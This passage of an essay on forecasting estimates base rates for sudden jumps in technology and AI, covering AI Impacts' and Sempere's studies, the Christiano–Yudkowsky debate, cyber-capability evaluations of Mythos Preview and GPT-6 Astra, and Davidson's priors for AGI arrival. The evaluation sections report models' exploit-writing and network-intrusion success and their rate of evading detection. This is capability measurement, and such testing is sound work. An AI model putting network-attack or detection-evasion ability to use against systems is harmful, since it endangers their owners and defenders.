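years of progress, less the time since the last data point. A fivefold step is worth about 162 years if the metric had been growing by 1 percent a year, but only about nine years if it had been growing by 20 percent.

When the earlier data are sparse or noisy, a new data point can be a century ahead of the best guess without being very surprising. A researcher therefore judged whether each jump clearly departed from an established trend, and AI Impacts calls the jumps that did "robust".

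### What the 38 trends showed

AI Impacts measured 38 trends, and 12 of them (32 percent) had at least one large, robust jump. Ten events caused all these jumps.

| Event | Metric | Size of the jump in years |
|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser, about 2650 BC | Height of the tallest structure | More than 1,000 |
| SS *Great Eastern*, 1850s | Ship size | About 400 |
| First transatlantic telegraph, 1858 | Speed of a short message across the Atlantic | 2,085 |
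| Second transatlantic telegraph, 1866 | The same | 1,335 |
| Paris Gun, 1918 | Altitude reached by a man-made object | 227 |
| First non-stop transatlantic flight, 1919 | Speed of a military payload across the Atlantic | 351 |
| George Washington Bridge | Longest bridge span | More than 100 |
| Nuclear weapons, 1945 | Explosive energy per unit of weight | About 7,000 |
| First intercontinental missile, 1957 | Speed of a military payload across the Atlantic | About 500 |
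| A ceramic superconductor, 1987 | Highest temperature of superconduction | 140 |

Four of the ten events involve the speed of crossing the Atlantic. Grace (2020), in *Discontinuous progress in history*, traces the 1919 jump to a threshold, the range a plane needed to cross the ocean. The Wright brothers' first aeroplane could fly at about 30 miles an hour, roughly the average speed of the fastest liner in 1909, but it couldn't cross an ocean, so it didn't affect the record. Planes kept getting faster, and by the time one could make the crossing, it was about four times as fast as the best ship. Many years of gradual improvement therefore appeared in the record as a single jump.

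The missile of 1957 also had to pass a threshold. A ballistic missile has to travel at about 7,000 knots to cross the Atlantic, so the first one to do it was bound to be much faster than any aeroplane. Grace notes that someone watching rocket speeds could have predicted that jump.

Neither of the two AI trends contained a jump of even ten years. AlexNet, the neural network that won an image-recognition contest in 2012 and helped start the boom in deep learning, was only a few years ahead of the trend in the contest's earlier results. This is weak evidence, because the contest had been running for only two years. The chess record is much longer, and the rating of the best program rose so smoothly between 1984 and 2018 that a point about four years ahead of the trend stands out on the graph. An advance can still be important without a large jump on a metric, since AlexNet changed the direction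 of its field without one in its error rate.

AI Impacts also found that trends had an average of one large, robust jump per thousand years. About 1.4 percent of new data points, which are mostly new records, were jumps of this kind.

These frequencies are probably too high for technology in general, because AI Impacts picked trends that looked likely to jump. The group treats them as only a loose upper bound, partly because it studied some trends for only a short period and may have missed jumps outside it.

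### Sempere's list of 50 technologies

The forecaster Nuño Sempere tried to avoid this selection by taking 50 technologies from a Wikipedia list on the history of technology, whose editors presumably weren't thinking about jumps. After reading briefly about each, Sempere judged that 19 had a discontinuity, 13 might have had one and 18 probably had none. Of the 19 discontinuities, 12 were "big", which is 24 percent of the 50 technologies.

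Sempere didn't measure these jumps in years, and admitted that someone interested in discontinuities may see too many of them. To compare the result with AI Impacts' figures, he guessed that a third of the 12 would prove large and robust on closer study. That makes four in 50, which he rounded up to 10 percent. The guess looks reasonable, because AI Impacts had investigated eight of the same technologies and found large, robust jumps in three.

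To estimate the yearly rate, Sempere averaged the time before the first big jump among the technologies that had one. Counting from the first mention of each technology gives 1,055 years, or about 0.1 percent a year. But the histories of aviation and aluminium go back centuries before anyone could do much with either. Counting from 1750, or from the technology's beginning if that was later, and leaving out printing, gives 88 years, or about 1 percent a year, which is more than ten times the first rate.

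Sempere then adjusted the figures for AI to a 30 percent chance of a large, robust jump at some point and, if AI does have one, a 2 percent chance per year. He mentioned that GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, may have been a jump, but otherwise relied on his experience as a forecaster. He said that more thought might change the numbers substantially, and that such rates might apply only while humans do the research.

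### Turning the frequencies into a forecast

Each row of the table gives a chance that one chosen measure of AI will make a large, robust jump in the next ten years.

| Basis | Calculation | Chance in ten years |
|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts, with the years of all trends pooled | 1 − 0.9998¹⁰ | 0.2% |
| AI Impacts, average yearly rate per trend | 1 − 0.999¹⁰ | 1% |
| Sempere, before adjusting for AI | 10% × (1 − 0.99¹⁰) | 1% |
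| Sempere, adjusted for AI | 30% × (1 − 0.98¹⁰) | 5.5% |
| AI Impacts, rate per data point, with 20 new records | 1 − 0.986²⁰ | 25% |
| The same, using only trends that jumped at least once | 1 − 0.951²⁰ | 63% |

The pooled rate is lower than the average because a few trends cover thousands of years with poor data and few recorded changes. The gap between 1 and 25 percent comes from whether each trial is a year or a new record. A chance of 0.1 percent a year is compatible with 1.4 percent per record only if records come about 14 years apart, as they roughly did in these histories. AI benchmarks often have a new record every few months, so the choice of trial makes a large difference. It also affected Ada and Byron's earthquake estimates.

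The 25 percent is probably too high. When records come twice a year, each one is usually a smaller improvement than a record that took 14 years, so it is less likely to contain a century's worth of progress. But the 1 percent could be too low, because it comes from treating a year with thousands of researchers and dozens of new models like a year in the history of cathedral building.

Another way to avoid the choice is to measure the share of progress that came from jumps. Large, robust jumps accounted for about 14 percent of the total progress in AI Impacts' trends. This suggests that if AI eventually reaches human level on some measure, it has about a 14 percent chance of passing that level during a large jump. This may be the most useful historical figure for someone planning how much warning to expect.

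The chance of seeing a jump also rises with the number of measures a forecaster tracks. If each of 50 independent measures has a 1 percent chance of jumping within ten years, the chance that at least one does is 39 percent. Real measures of AI overlap, which lowers the figure, but a forecast about "some important capability" still needs a higher prior than one about a single named benchmark.

### The reference-class problem

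The philosopher Alan Hájek argued in 2007 that the reference-class problem, usually raised against people who define probability as a frequency, also applies to the other accounts of probability, at least those that offer any guidance. Someone who treats probability as a degree of belief still needs a reason to start from 1 percent instead of 25 percent, and that reason will usually be a comparison with some class of cases. Hájek's answer was to treat conditional probabilities as basic. A jump then has one probability given that AI is like AI Impacts' trends and another given that it is like Sempere's technologies, but no probability independent of any class.

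A forecaster can follow this advice by always stating the reference class along with the probability. But the advice doesn't show which class to use for a decision, and the history of technology leaves many to choose from, even after the forecaster has accounted for how the cases were selected.

How often large jumps appear depends heavily on the type of metric. AI Impacts separated "features" of a product, such as a ship's size, from measures closer to the product's purpose, such as cotton ginned per person per day. Eleven of the 16 product features had a large jump, robust or not, while none of the six measures of product performance did. Nuclear weapons were a jump of about 7,000 years of progress in energy per unit of weight, but not clearly any progress in the cost of an explosion. The Paris Gun held the altitude record because the German army wanted to frighten Paris from 75 miles away,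 and nobody had been trying hard to reach high altitudes.

A benchmark that measures how well a model can hack into software is probably closer to performance than to a feature, because it roughly captures what an attacker wants. That points to the class with no large jumps in six trends. By the rule of succession, the chance for a seventh trend would be 1 in 8, compared with 2 in 3 for another product feature. (Both figures cover a trend's whole studied history, which was often more than a century, so neither is a ten-year forecast.)

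The size of a jump also depends on the assumed shape of the trend. The *Great Eastern* weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship, which put it roughly 400 years ahead of the trend if ship size was growing exponentially. But British warships had been growing faster than exponentially, along a curve that reached infinite size in the late 1860s, and the *Great Eastern* was 11 to 13 years ahead of that curve. Ships were obviously never going to become infinitely large, but a forecaster who expects a trend to steepen will see fewer jumps in it.

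### Does AI belong in any of these classes?

In 2021 Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher known for his warnings about AI, debated whether the historical base rate applies to AI at all.

Christiano argued that when something is obviously valuable, many people work on it and try many approaches. In fields with a lot of money and effort, most progress has been gradual by most measures, and he saw no good reason to make AI an exception. New approaches generally start out worse than what they will replace, as solar panels, early cars and digital computers did, and in big fields investors usually notice them before they take the lead. Because the old and new technologies both improve continuously, an observer can estimate when the new one will overtake the old. Christiano accepted that a small group sometimes overtakes everyone by surprise, but thought that such cases account for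 very little of total progress. He expected AI's performance to grow fairly predictably, but did not take this to mean that AI would be safe.

Yudkowsky thought the important abilities might depend on a threshold. His best-known analogy is a nuclear reactor. As builders add uranium, the average number of new fissions each fission causes rises gradually. The reaction dies out if that number is below one, but grows on its own once the number is even slightly above one. Steady progress in the input therefore produces an abrupt change in the result, and a long record of nothing happening below the threshold can't be used to predict what happens above it. He also cited startups that succeed where large companies fail as evidence that people in a crowded, well-funded field can still miss an important idea.

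AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* (2018) goes through several arguments on this side. One is that humans are vastly more successful than other apes although little evolutionary time separates them, so a small improvement in brains may bring an enormous gain in ability. AI Impacts replies that evolution wasn't selecting for science or engineering. Developers who aim directly at such abilities would probably build a somewhat worse version first. Another argument is that intelligence may rest on one simple idea, whose discovery would bring most of the benefit at once. The reply is that people have discovered many simple and valuable things before, and large jumps were still rare. AI Impacts found none of the arguments compelling but considered the question open. (A further argument, that AI will speed up its own development, concerns how fast progress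 runs after AI research is automated more than the chance of a single jump.)

A good response to Christiano accepts most of his evidence but argues that trends may hold well between new ideas and break when one arrives. If such an idea has a 3 percent chance of appearing in any year, someone who always predicts a straight line will be right in 97 percent of years and still have a 26 percent chance of being wrong at least once in a decade. A good record at forecasting next year's models is therefore weak evidence about the next ten years.

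The historical evidence favours Christiano on measured progress towards goals that many people are paying for, though it includes only a handful of such metrics. It has little bearing on whether AI has a threshold like the reactor's. A forecaster could give 80 percent weight to Christiano's view and 20 percent to Yudkowsky's, and put the chance of a large jump within ten years at 1 percent if Christiano is right and 40 percent if Yudkowsky is. The combined forecast is 8.8 percent, and 8 of the 8.8 points come from Yudkowsky's view. Refining the historical rate would barely change the result, while lowering the weight on Yudkowsky's view from 20 to 10 percent would cut it almost in half.

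### Claude Mythos Preview

The dispute got a partial test in April 2026, when Anthropic restricted access to its model Claude Mythos Preview because of its hacking ability. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about fifteen security benchmarks into one index. Most of them measure how well a model can write exploits, which use a software flaw to make a program do something its owner doesn't allow. Scores had followed a straight line since early 2025, and Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of that line, with a 90 percent interval of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead.

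Seven months is 6 percent of the ten years that AI Impacts requires for even a moderate jump, so by that standard progress was continuous. But the standard is nearly impossible to meet in a field moving this fast. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tracks the length of security tasks that models can complete, measured by how long a human expert would need. AISI calls this an inexact predictor of performance, since AI struggles with some tasks that people do quickly, but uses it because it shows a trend. *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports that in February AISI estimated this length had been doubling every 4.7 months. At that pace, a ten-year jump is more than 25 doublings, or a factor of about 48 million. A model that could do one-hour tasks would have to jump to tasks that take an expert over 5,000 years.

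Forecasters who borrow AI Impacts' rates are estimating the chance of a far more extreme event than most people mean by a sudden jump in AI. On a measure that doubles every 4.7 months, a result seven months ahead of trend is 2.8 times the expected value. A jump of that size could matter a lot to anyone defending a network, but AI Impacts' data don't include a frequency for jumps so small. Forecasters can be clearer by stating the size of an AI jump as a factor or in months, then finding a base rate for jumps of that size in AI's own record.

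The slope of the trend may be a bigger source of error than jumps. In November 2025 AISI estimated that task length was doubling every eight months. Three months later it had shortened its estimate to 4.7 months, and then Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 both far exceeded the new trend. AISI couldn't tell whether they were an isolated break or the start of a faster trend. Over two years, task length grows 8-fold with a doubling time of eight months and about 34-fold with one of 4.7 months. If the faster rate held, a forecaster using the older estimate would find models 17 months ahead of schedule after those two years, even if no single model had jumped.

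Grace also found at least one fairly sharp change in the rate of progress in 15 of AI Impacts' 38 trends, and in 14 of those a change coincided with a discontinuity. She warned that this was a quick observation that someone should check. If the pattern is confirmed, a forecaster who sees a jump should expect faster progress afterwards instead of a return to the old trend line.

People disagreed about whether Mythos Preview had broken the trend in *general* ability, partly because they compared it with different trends. thezvi reports in *Claude Mythos #3* that the writer Ramez Naam found the model well above the trend for Anthropic's own models. Naam found no acceleration when he compared it with models from all companies, because Anthropic had gone from trailing OpenAI to being narrowly ahead. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt questioned whether that analysis was meaningful. The trend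 for all companies seems better for forecasting the best AI available to anyone, though a company's own trend seems more relevant to its next model.

The evidence is also less clear for finding flaws than for exploiting them. Epoch AI found that reports of serious flaws from 21 major organisations were 142 percent above their 2025 level in April and 262 percent above it in May. Spending may explain some of this apparent jump, because Anthropic had offered up to $100 million in free use of its models to find such flaws, and earlier models might have found many of them with the same budget. Mythos Preview found only one minor flaw in curl, a widely used program that AI tools had already examined. Forecasters should state whether a jump caused by sudden spending counts. AI Impacts counted nuclear weapons, which followed the enormous spending of the Manhattan Project.

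In *Have Mythos' cyber capabilities been overstated?*, Wiblin was evenly split on that question but pointed out that straight lines on graphs don't rule out huge jumps in practical impact. The transatlantic flight of 1919 is a good example.

### A test that went from never solved to always solved

A much more abrupt result came in December. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a simulated company network with strong security and no deliberately planted way in. GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, failed in every attempt. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 of its completed runs and GPT-6.2 Astra in all 12. The conditions favoured the models, since their safeguards were off, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave them more initial access than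 AISI intended. Even so, the result surprised AISI, which had built the test and predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*.

AI Impacts' method cannot measure the size of this jump. The success rate had been zero, so the earlier rate of progress was also zero, and any success would count as infinitely many years of progress. AI Impacts leaves out such cases because every metric that starts at zero has such a jump. There was also no past trend to fit, because the models solved the test the first time AISI used it, according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026).

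Tests with many tasks show a smaller change between the same generations. In *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the security-testing company Irregular compared GPT-6 Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol on 226 challenges involving real software and hardware. Sol solved 34 (15 percent) and Astra solved 86 (38 percent). On a separate set of long attack scenarios, the average success rate rose from 27 percent for Sol to 59 percent for Astra, while the ability to evade detection hardly changed, going from 51 to 52 percent.

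These gains are large, but far smaller than a move from never succeeding to always succeeding. The difference comes partly from looking at one task instead of many. At least 52 of Irregular's challenges went from unsolved to solved. Someone who had watched only one of those would have seen the ability appear suddenly, but the share solved across all the challenges rose by 23 percentage points, because the challenges differ in difficulty and don't all get solved at once.

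Gradual improvement can also look abrupt on a long task, because an attack succeeds only if every necessary step does. Suppose an attack has 32 steps and a model has the same, independent chance of success at each. It completes the attack in 3 percent of runs if that chance is 90 percent, 52 percent of runs if it is 98 percent, and 94 percent of runs if it is 99.8 percent. AISI saw part of this pattern in April, in a simulated 32-step attack on an easier network. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that the average number of steps completed rose from 16 with the best earlier model to 22 with Mythos Preview, while full completions rose from none to 3 in 10.

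All 23 successful runs were also on the same network, so they are far from independent and give little idea of how often these models would break into a different one.

For pass-or-fail tests, a better base rate is the share of unsolved tasks that the next generation of models solves. GPT-6 Astra solved at least 52 of the 192 challenges that GPT-5.6 Sol had failed, or 27 percent. If that rate held for three generations, an unsolved challenge would have a 61 percent chance of being solved. But neither model solved any challenge in Irregular's hardest category, so someone who put Zero Energy in that category would have given it a much lower chance. The estimate still depends on the choice of reference class, although the cases to choose from are more relevant.

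A pass-or-fail test exaggerates the change in a model's underlying skill, but it may describe the consequences well. An intruder who could take over a network by completing 32 steps may leave with nothing after completing 31. Forecasters therefore need the count of completed steps to see a change coming, much as rocket speeds could have given warning of the missile of 1957, and the pass-or-fail result to know when it has arrived.

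## Setting a prior for when AGI arrives

Nobody has an agreed list of the steps to AGI, so nobody can count how many are complete. *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* (Davidson, 2021) sets a probability without such a count. Tom Davidson, who wrote the report for Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds work on risks from AI, asked what someone could reasonably believe after going into isolation in 1956, the year of the Dartmouth conference, usually taken as the start of AI research. Each year this person learns how many people work on AI, how much computing power they use, and whether AGI exists yet, but nothing else about what AI can do.

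Davidson calls the resulting forecast a semi-informative prior, because it uses a few coarse facts and leaves out detailed evidence. He concentrated on the chance of AGI by the end of 2036. (The date allowed a comparison with Holden Karnofsky of Open Philanthropy, who had said in 2016 that transformative AI had a better than 10 percent chance of arriving within 20 years.)

### What Laplace's rule implies

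The simplest method is Laplace's rule of succession, with each year of AI research as a trial. By the end of 2020 there had been 64 trials and no AGI. The chance of 16 more years without it is

65/66 × 66/67 × … × 80/81 = 65/81,

which leaves a 20 percent chance of AGI by 2036.

Anyone who applied the same rule in 1956 would have given AGI a 50 percent chance of arriving in the first year of research and a 91 percent chance within ten years. With one-month trials, the ten-year figure would have been 99 percent. People already knew in 1956 that ambitious research projects rarely succeed in their first year, but a flat prior leaves this out. The 64 failures correct only part of that early optimism, so Davidson concluded that 20 percent was also too high.

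### The four inputs

Davidson kept the basic picture of a series of trials with the same unknown chance of success, but let the forecaster choose four inputs.

- The start date is when serious attempts began. Failures before it don't count, because they reveal little about the chance of success afterwards.
- The trial definition states what counts as one attempt, such as a calendar year or a 1 percent increase in computing power.
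- The first-trial probability is the chance, judged before any trials, that the first one brings AGI. Laplace's rule sets it at one half.
- The number of virtual successes controls how far each failure lowers the estimate. Laplace's rule uses one.

If the first-trial probability is 1/*N* and there are *v* virtual successes, then after *n* failures the next trial succeeds with probability

1 / (*N* + *n*/*v*).

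With one virtual success, the chance that the next trial fails is (*N* − 1 + *n*)/(*N* + *n*). Multiplying these chances over *m* further trials cancels everything except the first numerator and the last denominator, so the chance of no AGI in *m* more trials is

(*N* − 1 + *n*) / (*N* − 1 + *n* + *m*).

Davidson's best guess for the first-trial probability was 1/300. With 64 failures and 16 years to go, the chance of no AGI by 2036 is 363/379, so the chance of AGI by then is 4.2 percent.

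The formula also gives an even chance of success within the first *N* − 1 trials. A first-trial probability of 1/300 therefore means believing in 1956 that AGI was as likely to arrive by 2255 as after it. The choice of unit doesn't change the result if the belief stays the same. In months, the same belief is an even chance within 3,588 months, and the formula again gives 4.2 percent. Ada and Byron disagreed about earthquakes because each let the unit determine the prior.

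The number of virtual successes represents how sure the forecaster was at the outset about AGI's difficulty. In an example from Epoch AI's *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2022), a forecaster starts with a first-trial probability of 1/100 and then sees 100 failures. With one virtual success, the estimate for the next trial falls to 1/200. With ten, it falls only to 1/110, which Davidson considered too small a change. With a tenth of a virtual success, just 50 failures cut the estimate to 1/600, which he thought far too large a change. He preferred values between a half and one. If the first-trial probability is 1/300, the choice has little effect on the probability of AGI by 2036, which is 3.6 percent with half a virtual success and 5.1 percent with ten.

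(Epoch AI reports Davidson's first-trial probability as 4 percent, apparently confusing it with the result for 2036. A first-trial probability of 4 percent would give a 15 percent chance by 2036.)

The start date also has a small effect, within reason. Starting in 2000, when a computer with roughly the power of a human brain first cost less than about $1 billion, gives 4.8 percent, and starting in 1945, with the first digital computer, gives 4.1 percent. Starting in 5000 BC, on the grounds that people have always tried to automate their work, gives 0.22 percent, but this counts a year in the Bronze Age the same as a year of modern research. When Davidson weighted each year by its technological progress, the years from 5000 BC to 1956 counted as only 139 modern years, and the result was 3.1 percent.

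The first-trial probability matters much more. At 1/50 the chance of AGI by 2036 is 12 percent, and at 1/3,000 it is 0.5 percent.

### Where 1/300 comes from

Few people have an intuition about how likely a research field is to succeed in its first year, so Davidson asked how likely success would be over several decades and worked backwards. For example, a 25 percent chance within 100 years of effort corresponds to a first-trial probability of 1/300, because 100/(299 + 100) is about 25 percent.

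Davidson looked for such chances in four reference classes. He considered the most relevant to be ambitious but feasible technology that a serious scientific field is trying to build. He listed 11 past achievements, with a median completion time of 75 years. An optimist could conclude that AGI had a 50 percent chance within 50 years, which means a first-trial probability of about 1/50. Because the list leaves out fields that failed, Davidson settled on 25 percent within 100 years, a first-trial probability of 1/300. He also set a floor of 1/3,000, since anything lower would give a serious field less than about a 3 percent chance of achieving a central aim in a century.

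Another reference class is the technologies that scientists were trying to build in 2020, which include AGI. A method that gave all of them good odds would predict an implausible number of breakthroughs. Davidson supposed that ten of these technologies would transform society if built, and that an average of fewer than 0.5 of them would arrive in ten years. That caps the first-trial probability at 1/100. If he expected fewer than 0.25, the cap would be 1/300. He had very little confidence in either figure.

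AGI might also change work and society as much as anything in history. Davidson assumed two earlier developments on that scale and made the chance of another proportional to the pace of technological progress, which gave a cap of 1/130. He acknowledged that there may be no real precedents.

Mathematical conjectures are the reference class with the best data. AI Impacts studied how long notable conjectures stay open and found that an unsolved one has about a 1 in 170 chance of being solved in any given year. Davidson considered this class the least informative because he doubted that solving a conjecture was much like building AGI.

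He combined the four by judgement, without a formula, into a range from 1/1,000 to 1/100 and a best guess of 1/300. He called all the arguments fairly weak and thought that a reasonable person's estimate could be at least three times higher or lower. He chose these classes because he could get usable numbers from them, and admitted that others might be more relevant. His reviewers suggested several, including ancient ambitions such as immortality and turning lead into gold cheaply, which would presumably have lowered the estimate.

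### Counting researchers and computing power

A calendar year is a crude trial because it counts the same whether ten people or ten thousand are working on the problem. In a second version of the model, each trial is a 1 percent increase in the total researcher-years spent on AI. Davidson used percentages because he was unsure even of the order of magnitude of the effort AGI would need. If the number of researchers grows by a constant percentage each year, each year contains the same number of trials.

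To set the first-trial probability, he assumed that his calendar-year figures were right for a field growing at a typical rate. He took that rate to be 4.3 percent a year, the average growth in the effective number of US researchers from 1930 to 2014. AI was growing faster, at about 11 percent a year judging by its published papers. Each year of AI research therefore counts as about 2.5 years in a typical field, so the 64 past years become 159 and the 16 future years become 40. The chance of AGI by 2036 is then 40/(299 + 159 + 40), or 8 percent. Faster growth adds both past failures and future opportunities, but the opportunities matter more because failures were never very surprising with a prior as low as 1/300.

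A third version counts 1 percent increases in the computing power used to train the largest AI system so far. It requires converting growth in research into equivalent growth in computing power. OpenAI had found that better algorithms cut the computing needed for a given score on an image-recognition test 44-fold in seven years, or about five and a half halvings. Total researcher-years had roughly doubled over the same period, so Davidson treated one doubling of research as equivalent to five doublings of computing power. The resulting probability of AGI by 2036 was 7 percent if spending grew modestly and 13 percent if it grew very fast.

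He averaged these with three more speculative estimates based on biology. One assumes an even chance of AGI once a training run uses as many operations (basic arithmetic steps) as a human brain performs in 30 years, which he put at 10²⁴. The other two use the computation in all animal nervous systems over the course of evolution, put at 10⁴¹ operations. The average for the computing version was 15 percent. It is higher partly because two of the estimates start counting later, when training runs reached 10²¹ operations, and so include very few failures.

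### Weighting several priors

Davidson gave each version a starting weight, then used Bayes's theorem to shift weight away from those under which AGI would probably have arrived by now.

The weights can shift a lot. Suppose a forecaster gives equal weight to first-trial probabilities of 1/10, 1/100 and 1/1,000. The chances of 64 years without AGI under these are 12, 61 and 94 percent, so after 2020 the weights become 7, 36 and 56 percent. The chance of AGI by 2036 is then 5.4 percent. Keeping the weights equal would give 9.5 percent. It would also be inconsistent, because the forecaster's probability for a two-year period would depend on whether they calculated it in one step or two.

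One of the weighted hypotheses is that AGI is impossible. It works like the lump of probability on "never" in Haldane's rule but has much less effect here. If "impossible" starts at 20 percent and the rest goes on a first-trial probability of 1/300, the 64 failures raise it only to 23 percent, because someone who never expected AGI to come quickly learns little from its absence. Including this hypothesis lowers the forecast for 2036 from 4.2 to 3.2 percent. With a first-trial probability of 1/10 instead, the same failures would raise "impossible" to 67 percent.

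Davidson combined the inputs into three estimates, and set the weights by intuition.

| | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-trial probability for a calendar year | 1/1,000 | 1/300 | 1/100 |
| Weight on a late start date | None | 15% | 80% |
| Weight on calendar years | 50% | 30% | 10% |
| Weight on researcher-years | 30% | 30% | 40% |
| Weight on computing power | 0% | 30% | 40% |
| Weight on "impossible" | 20% | 10% | 10% |
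| Chance of AGI by 2036 | 1% | 8% | 18% |
| Chance of AGI by 2100 | 5% | 20% | 35% |

The low and high columns are meant to be extreme, since each combines several pessimistic or optimistic assumptions. Davidson also argued more generally that decades of failed attempts are a poor reason for a very low forecast. Anyone whose forecast in 2021 was well below 5 percent must have started from a low first-trial probability, because 64 failures alone can't bring a forecast down that far.

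### A yearly chance that only falls

The model assumes that every trial has the same chance of success and that only our estimate of that chance changes. Each failure lowers the estimate, so the estimated yearly chance of AGI is highest at the start. In the calendar version, it falls from 1 in 300 for 1957 to 1 in 370 for 2027. It is implausible that AGI was more likely to arrive in 1957, when researchers had barely started and computers were tiny.

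Davidson's first reply was to start counting later, for example in 1966 if AGI had no chance in the field's first ten years. He did not find this fully satisfactory, because the real chance would have risen slowly instead of jumping from zero in that year. His second reply was a model in which AGI needs several separate achievements, each with its own unknown difficulty. The yearly chance then starts near zero, rises for some decades and slowly declines. He kept the chance of success within the first 100 years at about 25 percent to isolate the effect of the curve's shape. The forecast for 2036 rose from 4.2 percent to 5.4 percent with two achievements and 6.9 percent with a hundred. His third reply was a model in which the steps have to come in order. It behaved similarly, and after about 50 years its yearly chance was within a factor of two of the original model's.

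His last, more general reply was that the forecast depends mainly on how hard AGI seemed at the start, how much the failures should change that view, and how fast research is expected to grow. If those stay fixed, he argued, any reasonable curve will give a result for 2036 within a factor of two of his. He called the argument inconclusive.

These replies work for the person who has been in isolation since 1956. The models agree because none of them contains any information about how many steps remain, and for all that person knows, only one is left. By Davidson's own figures, if we know that three independent achievements are still missing and apply Laplace's rule to each separately, the chance of completing them all by 2036 falls from 20 percent to 0.8 percent. Knowing that only one small step remained would raise it just as dramatically. The constant-chance assumption is therefore a tolerable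 simplification only for a forecaster who doesn't look at AI's progress.

### Updating the forecast to the end of 2026

If AGI doesn't arrive in the last weeks of 2026, there will have been 70 failed years. With a first-trial probability of 1/300, the chance of ten more failed years is then 369/379, which leaves a 2.6 percent chance of AGI by 2036. This is lower than the earlier 4.2 percent almost entirely because ten years remain instead of 16.

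The last column of the table shows how strongly all other evidence would have to favour AGI by 2036 to bring the forecast to 50 percent.

| First-trial probability | AGI by 2036, as seen at the end of 2020 | As seen at the end of 2026 | Other evidence needed for 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 (Laplace) | 20% | 12% | 7 to 1 |
| 1/50 | 12% | 7.8% | 12 to 1 |
| 1/100 | 8.9% | 5.6% | 17 to 1 |
| 1/300 | 4.2% | 2.6% | 37 to 1 |
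| 1/1,000 | 1.5% | 0.9% | 107 to 1 |
| 1/3,000 | 0.5% | 0.3% | 307 to 1 |

Every forecast in the table fell during six years in which AI went from GPT-3 to solving hundreds of open problems in mathematics, because the model updates only on the fact that AGI has not arrived. In 2021, Davidson warned that the model's near-term forecasts were too high because it couldn't account for the best systems being nowhere near AGI. By late 2026, the capabilities of the best systems are a reason to raise the forecasts.

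A ratio of 37 to 1 means that the evidence we have seen is 37 times as probable if AGI arrives by 2036 as if it arrives later or never. Recent progress would be very surprising if AGI were centuries away, which is where this prior puts most of its probability. But progress is much less useful for telling 2035 from 2045. Using 1/300, the prior gives 2.6 percent to the years 2027 to 2036, 4.9 percent to 2037 to 2056, and 92.5 percent to everything after that. If the evidence ruled out every date after 2056 and fitted all earlier dates equally well, the chance of AGI by 2036 would be 2.6/(2.6 + 4.9), or 35 percent. Getting past 50 percent takes evidence about how fast AI is advancing, such as a measured trend and a defensible threshold for it to cross.

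Many current forecasters think they have such evidence. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues expect a superhuman AI researcher, which is not quite AGI, probably in 2027. A forecaster who thinks AGI would follow soon enough to have an 80 percent chance of arriving by 2036 needs evidence that outweighs the 1/300 prior by about 150 to 1. It's useful to make forecasters defend that ratio, though it isn't absurd.

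The prior also still matters somewhat after strong evidence. Evidence of 37 to 1 brings people who started at 1/1,000, 1/300 and 1/100 to 26, 50 and 69 percent, respectively.

Davidson's weighted mixture requires weaker evidence to reach 50 percent. He calculated that its probability of AGI by 2036 would fall from 8 to 4.6 percent if AGI had not arrived by 2025. Evidence with a likelihood ratio of 21 to 1 would raise that to 50 percent. However, his calculation relied on projections of computing power that turned out to be far too low.

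### Computing power grew faster than Davidson assumed

The largest training run Davidson knew of was GPT-3's, which used about 3 × 10²³ operations and cost about $4.6 million. He expected the price of computing to fall a hundredfold by 2036. His central estimate for the cost of the most expensive run by then was $1 billion, with a conservative figure of $100 million and an aggressive one of $100 billion. At the lower price, $1 billion would buy about 20,000 times as much computation as GPT-3 used, which amounts to growth of 1.9-fold a year.

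Spending passed the conservative figure within three years. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in 2023 that GPT-4 had cost more than $100 million to train. Epoch AI estimated that xAI's Grok 4, released in 2025, took about 5 × 10²⁶ operations to train, roughly 1,700 times GPT-3's total. That is growth of about 4.4-fold a year. At that pace, the 16 years of growth in Davidson's central estimate would be complete in 2027.

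The extra computing power affects the forecast in two ways. It has not produced AGI so far, but it may also be a sign of faster growth to come. One of Davidson's biological estimates, for example, puts 80 percent of the probability on AGI arriving between 10²¹ and 10⁴¹ operations, spread evenly over the 20 tenfold steps, so each step starts with 4 percent. By 2020 training runs had covered 2.7 steps without producing AGI, which raised the chance for each remaining step to about 4.5 percent. His conservative assumption of 3.3 more steps by 2036 then gave a 15 percent chance of AGI by that year.

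A run of 5 × 10²⁶ operations uses up 5.7 steps, which raises the chance for each remaining step to 5.2 percent. If computing power grows another thousandfold by 2036, the forecast is about 16 percent, so years of failure have not lowered it. If growth stalls because money, chips or electricity run short, the forecast falls towards zero. This version of the forecast therefore depends more on future investment in data centres than on the history of science.

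The faster growth also tested the idea that AGI had a 50% chance of arriving by the time a training run used 10²⁴ operations, the number a brain performs in 30 years. Training Grok 4 took 500 times that many.

### What happened to the mathematical conjectures

The reference class with the best data stopped giving reliable forecasts in 2026. In January, AI Impacts' rate implied that each notable open conjecture had a 0.6 percent chance of being solved that year. In May an OpenAI model found a counterexample to the "unit distance" conjecture, which Paul Erdős had made in 1946. Quanta Magazine describes this as the first historically significant proof by an AI model. In August OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* included a disproof of Connes's rigidity conjecture, a long-standing claim about when a certain algebraic object uniquely determines the group it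 is built from. The Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, was solved in September.

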